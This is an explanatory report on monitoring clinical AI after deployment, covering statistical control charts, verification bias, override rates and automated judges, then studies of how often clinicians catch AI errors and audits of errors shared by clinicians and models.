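In this invented series, the error rate doubles after month 4.

| Month | Errors in 100 cases | Errors minus 3 | Running total |
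|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 4 (alarm) |

Months 6 and 7 had no more errors than month 2, but the chart raises an alarm because the high results came in consecutive months. With these settings, the hospital would detect a doubling of the error rate after a little over four months on average and would have a false alarm about once every seven and a half years. Lowering the limit to three would cut the average delay to just over three months, but false alarms would come about every three years.

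The hospital has to choose between these on clinical grounds. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that if the purpose is to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model, detecting a change in performance quickly matters more than estimating its size precisely.

On a basic CUSUM chart, a run of difficult cases can look like a fault in the model. Risk-adjusted charts, which surgical departments have used to monitor operations, compare each result with the one expected given the patient's condition.

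Hospitals can also apply CUSUM to a model's inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study that used it to track how far incoming sound recordings differed from earlier ones in two COVID-19 datasets. Monitoring inputs needs no reference standard, so it can give a warning before the correct answers are known. But inputs can change without making the model less accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance.

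### Missed cases that nobody follows up

The reliability of a control chart depends on which cases are included, and staff seldom follow up patients whom the model did not flag. Suppose the model in the earlier example assesses 1,000 patients every month, 50 of them ill, and becomes less sensitive over a year.

| | At the audit | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 135 | 67 |
| Correct alerts | 40 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
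| Ill patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |

A hospital that follows up only the alerts would see that 30% are still correct, and staff might even welcome getting fewer alerts. But the model now misses three-fifths of ill patients, up from a fifth. Feng and colleagues trace this problem, known as verification bias, to work on diagnostic tests in the 1980s. A test's result often determines whether a patient has the biopsy that would show whether the test was right.

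The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged patients. In the example, the share of unflagged patients who are ill rises from 1.2% to 3.2%, and the hospital would need to check about 250 of them to detect that increase with the same power and false-alarm rate as before. A sample of only those patients who seem likely to have been missed can reveal new kinds of error, but it cannot be used to estimate how many patients the model misses overall. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, therefore recommend analysing it separately from the random sample.

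### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Feng and colleagues study a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician can respond to a high score by booking an appointment for five days after discharge. If the appointment prevents a readmission, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. A silent trial avoids this problem by hiding the model's outputs from clinicians.

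Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without help, and an appointment halves the risk. If clinicians book appointments for a random quarter of the flagged patients, about 35 will return, and 35% of the warnings will look correct. If clinicians come to trust the model and book appointments for all 100, only 20 will return, and the apparent share of correct warnings will fall to 20%. A control chart would raise an alarm at this drop, even though the model's predictions are as good as before and staff are using them better.

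The bias can also make the model look more accurate than it was. Clinicians may arrange appointments for some patients whom the model rated low-risk, and so keep some of them from returning. If developers retrain a model on such records, it may learn to underestimate the risk for patients like those whom treatment protected.

Randomising flagged patients to an appointment or an ordinary discharge would show how many return to hospital without the appointment. That may be acceptable when the appointment's benefit is uncertain, but a hospital could hardly withhold antibiotics from patients who appear to have sepsis. Statisticians can instead use existing records, giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. This works only if some flagged patients went untreated, because otherwise the records contain no evidence of what happens to flagged patients without treatment.

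### What override rates can and cannot show

Override rates are convenient to monitor because the software records them automatically. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* includes them among the measures that hospitals should monitor. They are useful for deciding where to investigate. If overrides double on one ward the week after an update, or cluster around one scanner, the hospital should find out why.

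Override rates are a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. Clinicians on one ward override exactly those 50, while clinicians on the other override ten wrong outputs and 40 correct ones. Both wards have an override rate of 5%, but the second has accepted 40 wrong outputs and rejected 40 correct ones.

A falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking its outputs. The rate can also stay level while the model gets worse, if automation bias grows at the same time. Kellogg and colleagues' list of measures for language models puts acceptance and editing rates under user preference, separate from accuracy. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) raises the general question of when data from a system's ordinary use can support claims about how well it works. A hospital can test whether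 its override rate reflects the model's performance by having independent clinicians review a random sample of both accepted and overridden outputs.

### Monitoring language models by capability

Conventional monitoring assumes that a model was trained for one task on one population and will perform worse as patients diverge from that population. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this assumption does not fit large language models, which were not trained for a particular clinical task or population. Their performance can still vary between patient groups, and it can change with the instructions staff give them or as the medical information they were trained on goes out of date. A hospital may also use one model for dozens of tasks, too many to monitor separately.

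One proposal is to monitor by capability, which means grouping tasks that rely on the same skill, such as summarising or translating. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Each task occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the results, it finds that the omissions happen when the input is too long. It can then shorten the inputs for all three tasks.

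Combining results across tasks can make a fault easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of outputs normally have an omission, and reviewers find three omissions in 100 outputs from each of three tasks. By chance, a single task would have three or more omissions about 8% of the time, but the three tasks together would have nine or more only about 0.4% of the time. Combining many tasks can also hide a fault that affects just one of them, so the hospital still needs to see each task's results.

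Kellogg and colleagues suggest keeping the work manageable by having automated measures and a second language model screen outputs frequently, with people reviewing the ones flagged. Reviewers would also need a random sample of the rest. Kellogg and colleagues accept that people must periodically check the automated judge, and that some very high-risk uses will still need individual monitoring. They acknowledge that the list of capabilities is incomplete and that many of the measures lack validation. Their proposal is a plausible way to organise monitoring, but they do not test whether it finds faults sooner than monitoring each task.

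### When checking a system changes it

The automated judge that Chen and colleagues tested flagged too many decisions as unsafe. Automated judges can also miss errors, especially omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed.

This becomes more serious when a hospital or vendor uses the judge's scores to improve the system, because the judge then influences what it is supposed to measure. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine an AI scribe that leaves out a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge has no criterion for follow-up instructions, the note can still score well. Developers who keep whichever version scores highest may then keep the omission or make it more common, while the scores continue to rise. This can happen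 without retraining, because a team that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one is also fitting the system to the judge's criteria.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new instruction reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as scored by a judge model, but also cut correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model tested. The reduction in overconfidence was 13.1 points when scored by a judge from a different model family. Abou Mrad and colleagues caution that several of their claims rest mainly on preprints. The exact figures do not affect the basic argument that any test used to guide a system's development becomes weaker evidence of how good the system is.

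They recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent of the development team and should not know which version they are rating or how the judge scored it. The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it return to the old version.

A judge can also drift, because its own vendor may update it. If clinicians start disagreeing with it more often, the cause could be the judge, the clinical system or a change in patients. Re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled shows whether the judge has changed. Clinicians also need to review new cases, because the fixed set may no longer resemble current ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest running a CUSUM on the rate at which clinicians disagree with the judge.

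### How much monitoring takes place

Available evidence suggests that monitoring is uncommon and often informal. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Hospitals may still monitor a tool that has no published plan, but *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that this work is rarely funded. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) says that most deployed radiology systems lack robust performance monitoring.

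Hospitals that want to improve their monitoring have little tested guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a literature review, found 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it included little on which metrics and statistical methods to use.

Some teams monitor a system without measuring its errors. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a project that followed AI scribes across 20 clinicians and 8,527 patient encounters. The project measured time spent on notes and clinician burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. The team behind the paper's own AI agent combined controlled experiments, output scoring, clinician feedback and technical monitoring in one continuous system. This shows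 that such monitoring is feasible, though the team knew of no earlier system that combined all four.

In November 2026, Yesil reported in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments had found none that described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not give the review's title, authors or journal, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

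The finding also doesn't fully support Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. A study may not report a mechanism that exists, especially if it was about the launch. Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of deployments, finding no such mechanism in any of them would be compatible with as many as a quarter of deployments having one.

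The gap that Yesil describes appears in the published guidance. Evans (2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating clinical decision software. Many recommended involving health professionals at other stages, but none suggested involving them in post-market surveillance.

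## How often clinicians catch a model's errors

When nobody monitors a model in use, patients depend on clinicians to catch its errors one output at a time. Two rates measure how well clinicians do this. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that clinicians correct. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that clinicians replace with a wrong decision.

The two wards described earlier had the same override rate, but the ward that overrode every wrong output and no correct ones had a catch rate of 100% and a false override rate of zero. The other ward overrode ten of 50 wrong outputs, a catch rate of 20%. It also overrode 40 of 950 correct outputs, so its false override rate was about 4% if each of those overrides led to a wrong decision.

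Researchers can measure either rate only if they know which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary care they rarely know. Most therefore plant errors or use old cases with known answers, then record what clinicians do.

### The steps of a review

To catch a model's error, a clinician has to notice that the output needs checking, gather evidence from outside the model, form a judgement, compare it with the output, and act on any difference. Suppose an AI scribe writes that a patient takes 50 mg of a drug when the patient said 25 mg. The doctor has to pause at the dose, look up the prescription, conclude that 25 mg is right, see that the note differs, and correct it before signing. A lapse at any step lets the error through. If a doctor did each step properly nine times out of ten, and lapses at different steps were unrelated, the doctor would catch only 59% of errors.

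Clinicians often miss an error because nothing prompts them to look for it, as when a risk score fails to flag an ill patient. A document that looks finished can also give them no reason to check. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that clinicians may come to regard AI-written notes as "good enough" and check them less and less carefully.

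Independent evidence can be hard to get. An AI scribe's note has to be checked against the consultation itself, and the doctor may have only a memory of it. Preston and colleagues point out that doctors usually have to wait until the consultation is over to check the note, and sometimes until they have seen several similar patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UC Davis pilot of AI scribes, physicians who assessed draft notes typically did so about four hours after the visit.

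A clinician who has already seen the model's answer may no longer be able to judge the case independently. Researchers interviewed in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before deciding for themselves. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment that separated this kind of deference from ordinary mistakes. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, once alone and once with an AI's estimate. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted a judgement as automation bias only when a pathologist who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This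 happened in about 7% of all AI-aided judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher.

Many of the pathologists kept their own first estimate when they compared it with the AI's. This protects patients from a model's errors, but it leads clinicians to reject correct outputs. The extra work and legal risk described earlier may also discourage clinicians from overriding an output they rightly distrust.

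### Doctors given faulty diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors registered in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

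The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive error-free recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Mean accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

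These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors, so the effect on those three was probably larger. If all six cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the doctors given faulty advice were right about 62% of the time on the three with errors. Some of them may not have read the faulty advice, so this figure doesn't measure how often doctors caught the errors.

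The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of following bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. It cannot show whether faulty advice is worse than none. It also cannot show whether the training helped, since every participant had received it. The sample was small, and the doctors worked from written cases with no patient to examine. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer models make fewer errors, but the trial did not test whether doctors would find the remaining ones easier to spot.

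An older experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023, did measure clinicians without AI. It asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points below the no-AI level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased one.

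Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations would help. Regulators had recommended them as a safeguard, on the theory that a clinician who sees what a model relied on can tell when to distrust it. About half the participants saw the chest X-ray with markings on the areas that had influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the markings for the biased models pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

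Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw these explanations. The improvement of 2.3 points over the group without explanations had a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be nothing or a modest benefit. Such explanations also add work to the review, because the clinician has to study the markings, recognise that the highlighted feature is irrelevant and discount the prediction. The experiment tested only image-based explanations, so a different kind might do better.

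### Drafted messages and notes

Many American health systems use generative AI to draft replies to patients' online messages for doctors to edit and send. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 such drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists as a misspelled drug name, outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

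PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

Editing is also a poor sign of effective review. For each faulty draft, at most nine doctors left the message unedited but at least 13 missed the error, so at least four must have edited the message without correcting it. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

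The study was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive the replies. It also had no group writing replies from scratch, so it cannot show how many of the same mistakes doctors would have made on their own. This matters most for the outdated vaccination advice, which a doctor who didn't know the current guidance could also have written.

Research on AI-written notes has mostly counted the errors in drafts that reviewers have to catch. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, using recordings with actor patients, existing research encounters and scenarios they had written. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The figure was 24.8% when they excluded invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented.

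Fox and colleagues had two language models try to refute each suspected error, and a third decided when the two disagreed. A physician on the team then reviewed 21 of the errors that passed this check and upheld 20. An independent clinician reviewed 12 and upheld all of them.

The result depended heavily on how strict the models were. They verified 9.3% of suspected errors in a test sample under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes containing a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A catch rate for notes would depend just as much on the standard, because researchers have to decide what counts as an error before they can calculate the share that doctors corrected.

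Taylor and colleagues studied an AI scribe's notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 UC Davis physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the assessed drafts and invented information in 11.5%. About 5% had the significant errors mentioned earlier, which the physicians thought could cause serious harm.

Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. This does not show that they failed to review those notes, since about two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported fault. The average share of words each doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which may reflect differences in writing style as much as in care. Taylor and colleagues could not calculate a catch rate because the only record of errors was the doctors' own reports, which left out any errors they overlooked.

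### Errors in medical images

Studies of medical images can measure clinician review more precisely, because a biopsy or later scan often shows the correct diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues made up ratings of how suspicious 50 mammograms looked and told 27 radiologists that the ratings came from a new AI product. They made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, but made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

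Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Reviewers also missed most of the AI's errors in a study of a real product. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 American physicians examine 750 images for eight abnormal findings. The AI disagreed with the expert reference standard in 12% of cases. The physicians also missed 70% of the abnormalities the AI missed, and they accepted about three-quarters of its false alarms, though the figures for false alarms vary slightly within the paper. Some of its authors work for Sonio, which makes the product.

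Automation bias explains only part of this low catch rate. Without AI, the same physicians found only 54.2% of the abnormalities, so they would probably have missed many of the ones it missed. A low catch rate can therefore reflect limited skill as well as deference to the AI. It can also occur even when AI improves overall performance. In this study, sensitivity rose to 88.5% with AI.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how radiologists review an AI's readings with how they review a colleague's. Four radiologists were the second readers of mammograms from 220 women. Either another radiologist or a commercial AI had read each case first and marked suspicious areas. The second readers could accept or dismiss these marks and add their own.

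Both rates can be calculated from the published results for the AI and human first readers combined. Of 1,760 first readings, each covering one breast, 446 were wrong. The second readers corrected 213 of these, a catch rate of 48%. They wrongly reversed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings, a false override rate of 5%. They corrected 49% of false alarms but only 38% of missed cancers, perhaps because a false alarm, unlike a missed cancer, puts a mark on the image.

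The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first, mainly because the radiologists dismissed its false alarms. Telling them that the first reader was an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

How often the readers caught the AI's errors depended on what the error looked like. They dismissed 63% of its false alarms about large calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. Of the 220 women, 85 had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, so the readers had good reason to stay alert. One author works for the company that makes the AI.

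### Why some errors are harder to see

Mistakes are harder to notice in fluent writing because it lacks the usual signs of error. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". The sentence would look normal to anyone who did not check the record, but the error could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

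Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one case, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding. A doctor skimming the note might miss the error, because most notes have an examination section.

In The Hospitalist, a researcher named Topaz says that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. A reviewer can check a stated allergy against the record, but will notice a missing one only if they remember the patient mentioning it. Topaz adds that scribes cannot record what nobody says aloud, such as a physical sign that the doctor notices but doesn't mention.

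Fox and colleagues report that audits relying on human reviewers generally find omissions to be the most common error in AI-written notes, making up 54% to 86% of errors. Their own figure was 23.1%, and they show that different counting standards could produce a gap this large. Doctors' reports may undercount omissions because doctors can report only the ones they notice.

Reviewers are also likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Medical Economics quotes Biro and colleagues as saying that complacency increases with a system's reliability, so the doctors may have read the faulty drafts less carefully because so many others were sound.

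When a model is rarely wrong, reviewers can learn from experience to ignore a warning sign. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 80% of a model's wrong outputs and 10% of its correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the phrase will appear in 160 wrong outputs and 80 correct ones, so two in three checks will find an error. If only ten of 1,000 are wrong, it will appear in eight wrong outputs and 99 correct ones. About 93% of checks will then find nothing, and a busy reviewer may reasonably stop making them. That reviewer will catch a smaller share of the errors, even though they are no harder to recognise.

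Most experiments show reviewers many more errors than they would meet when using a good model.

| Review task | Share of outputs that were wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted patient messages | 22% | About 33% |
| Mammograms with made-up AI ratings | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Mammograms read first by an AI or a radiologist | 25% | 48% |
| Fetal ultrasound images | 12% | 30% of misses, about a quarter of false alarms |

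The tasks in the table differ too much to show how the error rate affects the catch rate. If clinicians are less vigilant when errors are rare, these experiments overstate how many errors they would catch in daily work. But clinicians may also take more care when a mistake could hurt a real patient, which would have the opposite effect.

### Whether review is only symbolic

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a Lancet viewpoint, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh, that human oversight of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They say that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce review to a quick approval. They add that doctors in many low- and middle-income countries see so many patients that constant review is unrealistic and could even increase risk. They also object that relying on human oversight puts responsibility on individual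 clinicians and hides the role of institutions.

The word "symbolic" is too strong for clinician review in general. The radiologists in Strasbourg who gave mammograms a second reading corrected nearly half of the errors they were shown and reversed few correct readings. The message study does support those who call review symbolic, since most doctors in it approved most of the dangerous drafts.

People can do much better when finding errors is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues used 200 radiology reports with planted errors, including omissions and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Even the fastest reader needed 25 seconds per report. A doctor who is also treating patients may not have that much time for every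 output and will not know in advance that errors are present.

Clinicians who disagree with a model can also be right most of the time. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested the tool on children with brittle bone disease. Five or more radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76, including 52 fractures that the AI had missed. This result is of little help in estimating the catch rate, because it leaves out errors that most of the radiologists accepted. The study also had several radiologists look at the same image, which hospitals rarely arrange.

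The viewpoint's argument about people who belong to several disadvantaged groups holds even if the catch rate is high, because a single reviewer sees too few of them to notice a pattern. An auditor can also miss the pattern by testing one characteristic at a time. Suppose ill patients are split evenly between women and men, and half of each need an interpreter. If a model misses 30% of the women who need an interpreter and 10% of everyone else, an auditor who compares women with men will find miss rates of 20% and 10%. Comparing patients who need an interpreter with those who don't will give the same two rates. The auditor will find the 30% rate only by testing women who need an interpreter as a separate group.

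Sometimes the reviewer cannot detect even the individual error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which the interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. In ten of the 20 mistakes, the interpreter mistranslated or left out the patient's words. One scribe repeated eight of these and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language hears the same faulty translation, so the note matches their memory of the visit. Someone who speaks both languages would have to check the recording to find the error.

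## Measuring whether clinicians and models make the same mistakes

The interpreter's mistakes reached the notes because the doctor and the AI scribe relied on the same faulty translation. Clinicians and models can also fail on the same case without sharing a faulty source, for instance because a fracture is faint or a disease looks unusual. A second reader can correct the first reader's errors only on cases the second reader gets right, so the benefit depends on how much the two readers' errors overlap.

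Overall accuracy does not show how many mistakes a clinician and a model share. Suppose a clinician misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, and a hospital is choosing between two models that also misdiagnose 100 each. Model A is wrong about 60 of the clinician's 100 patients, and Model B is wrong about five of them. Model A could therefore correct at most 40 of the clinician's mistakes, and Model B at most 95. The clinician is also a better check on Model B because, working alone, they would be right about 95 of the 100 patients it misdiagnoses, compared with 40 for Model A.

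The double-fault rate is the share of cases that the unaided clinician and the model both get wrong, which is 6% with Model A and 0.5% with Model B. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, the double-fault rate equals the product of the two error rates, here 10% × 10%, or 1%.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers expected this to make systems much more reliable because they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

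Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

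The researchers then ran each program on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Four programmers made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. These shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Their result shows that working separately is not enough to make errors independent, but they caution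 that it may not extend to other programs, and it is not direct evidence about doctors.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this reasoning to a radiologist who uses software to look for breast cancer. If the two search the image separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is:

P(both miss) = P(radiologist misses) × P(software misses) + covariance

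The covariance is positive if the cancers that are hard for the radiologist also tend to be hard for the software. Suppose half of all cancers are easy and half are hard, and that the radiologist and the software each miss 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each misses 10% overall. Both miss the same cancer in 0.04% of easy cases and 3.24% of hard ones, an average of 1.64%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. This happens even though neither has influenced the other. The covariance can also be negative. Strigini and colleagues point out that software that was especially good at the cancers radiologists find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others.

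### The paired-error audit

There are reasons to expect clinicians and language models to fail on different cases. Clinicians get tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models invent facts and can change their answer when someone reorders the same information. But models learn largely from text that people wrote, and they may pick up the same habits of thought. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, therefore want each hospital to measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a language model. Their audit has five steps:

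1. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case before they see the model's answer.
2. The auditors run a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. They score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance.
4. They sort the cases into four cells, according to whether the clinician, the model, both or neither was wrong.
5. They repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

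In the example that Amoei and colleagues give, the first four steps produce these results for 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.71%, of cases. The observed double-fault rate is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as high. Auditors can also express the overlap as a correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two are always wrong on the same cases:

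(0.015 − 0.095 × 0.075) ÷ √(0.095 × 0.905 × 0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 0.10

Here, a correlation of 0.10 means that clinicians and the model share twice as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. Because that correlation sounds negligible, a hospital should also look at the number of shared errors.

The model could correct the clinician in the 80 cases where only the clinician was wrong, but could mislead them in the 60 where only the model was wrong. The unaided clinician was right in 60 of the 75 cases the model got wrong, so a reviewer who kept to their own judgement in those cases would have a catch rate of 80%. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been 90.5%.

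In practice, reviewers may defer to the model. If they give up their correct answer in a quarter of the 60 cases where only they were right, they will catch only 45 of the model's 75 errors, and the catch rate will fall to 60%. If they also accept the model's correction in half of the 80 cases where only the model was right, their errors will fall from 95 to 70. The tool would then have reduced errors overall while making the clinician a weaker check on it. The fifth step measures both effects. Comparing its results with the unaided answers would also show how much of a low catch rate, like the one in the fetal ultrasound study, comes from errors that clinicians would have made without the model.

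A clinician's opinion can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A model given the clinician's opinion is no longer an independent second reader, so auditors have to keep that opinion out of its input.

The overlap between the model's errors and the clinician's can change after an update, even one that makes the model more accurate. Suppose a new version makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 75, and the clinician also gets 30 of those 60 cases wrong. Accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94%, but the unaided clinician is now right in only half of the cases the model gets wrong. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit after any material version change, and acknowledge that this will be hardest where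 vendors update often.

### Setting a limit on shared errors

The hospital is supposed to set its limits before the audit. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model whose double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if clinician and model errors were independent. In their worked example, that limit is about 0.86%. The 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which is above the limit, so the hospital would reject the model.

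Passing is much harder for a model, because the whole interval has to lie below the limit. If the interval includes the limit, the audit is inconclusive and the hospital must score more cases or restrict where it uses the model. Suppose the clinician and the model had the same error rates as in the example, but made their errors independently. An audit of 1,000 cases would find about seven shared errors on average, but the model would pass only if there were two or fewer, which would happen in 3% of such audits. With 20,000 cases, the auditors would expect about 142 shared errors and could accept up to 145, so the model would pass 60% of the time.

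Few hospitals could check 20,000 cases. At ten minutes each, establishing the correct diagnoses would take one clinician about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Raising the limit to twice the expected rate would let an independent pair pass about 43% of 1,000-case audits, but it would also let through pairs with more overlap. A hospital of ordinary size can probably use this audit to detect severe overlap, but not to rule it out.

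Amoei and colleagues recommend a tighter limit for cases that could end in serious harm, but an audit may contain too few of these cases to estimate the overlap between clinicians' and the model's errors reliably. If 1% of cases end in such harm, an audit of 1,000 will contain about ten. Amoei and colleagues also suggest restricting a model to the kinds of case where the overlap is low, which requires a reliable estimate for each kind.

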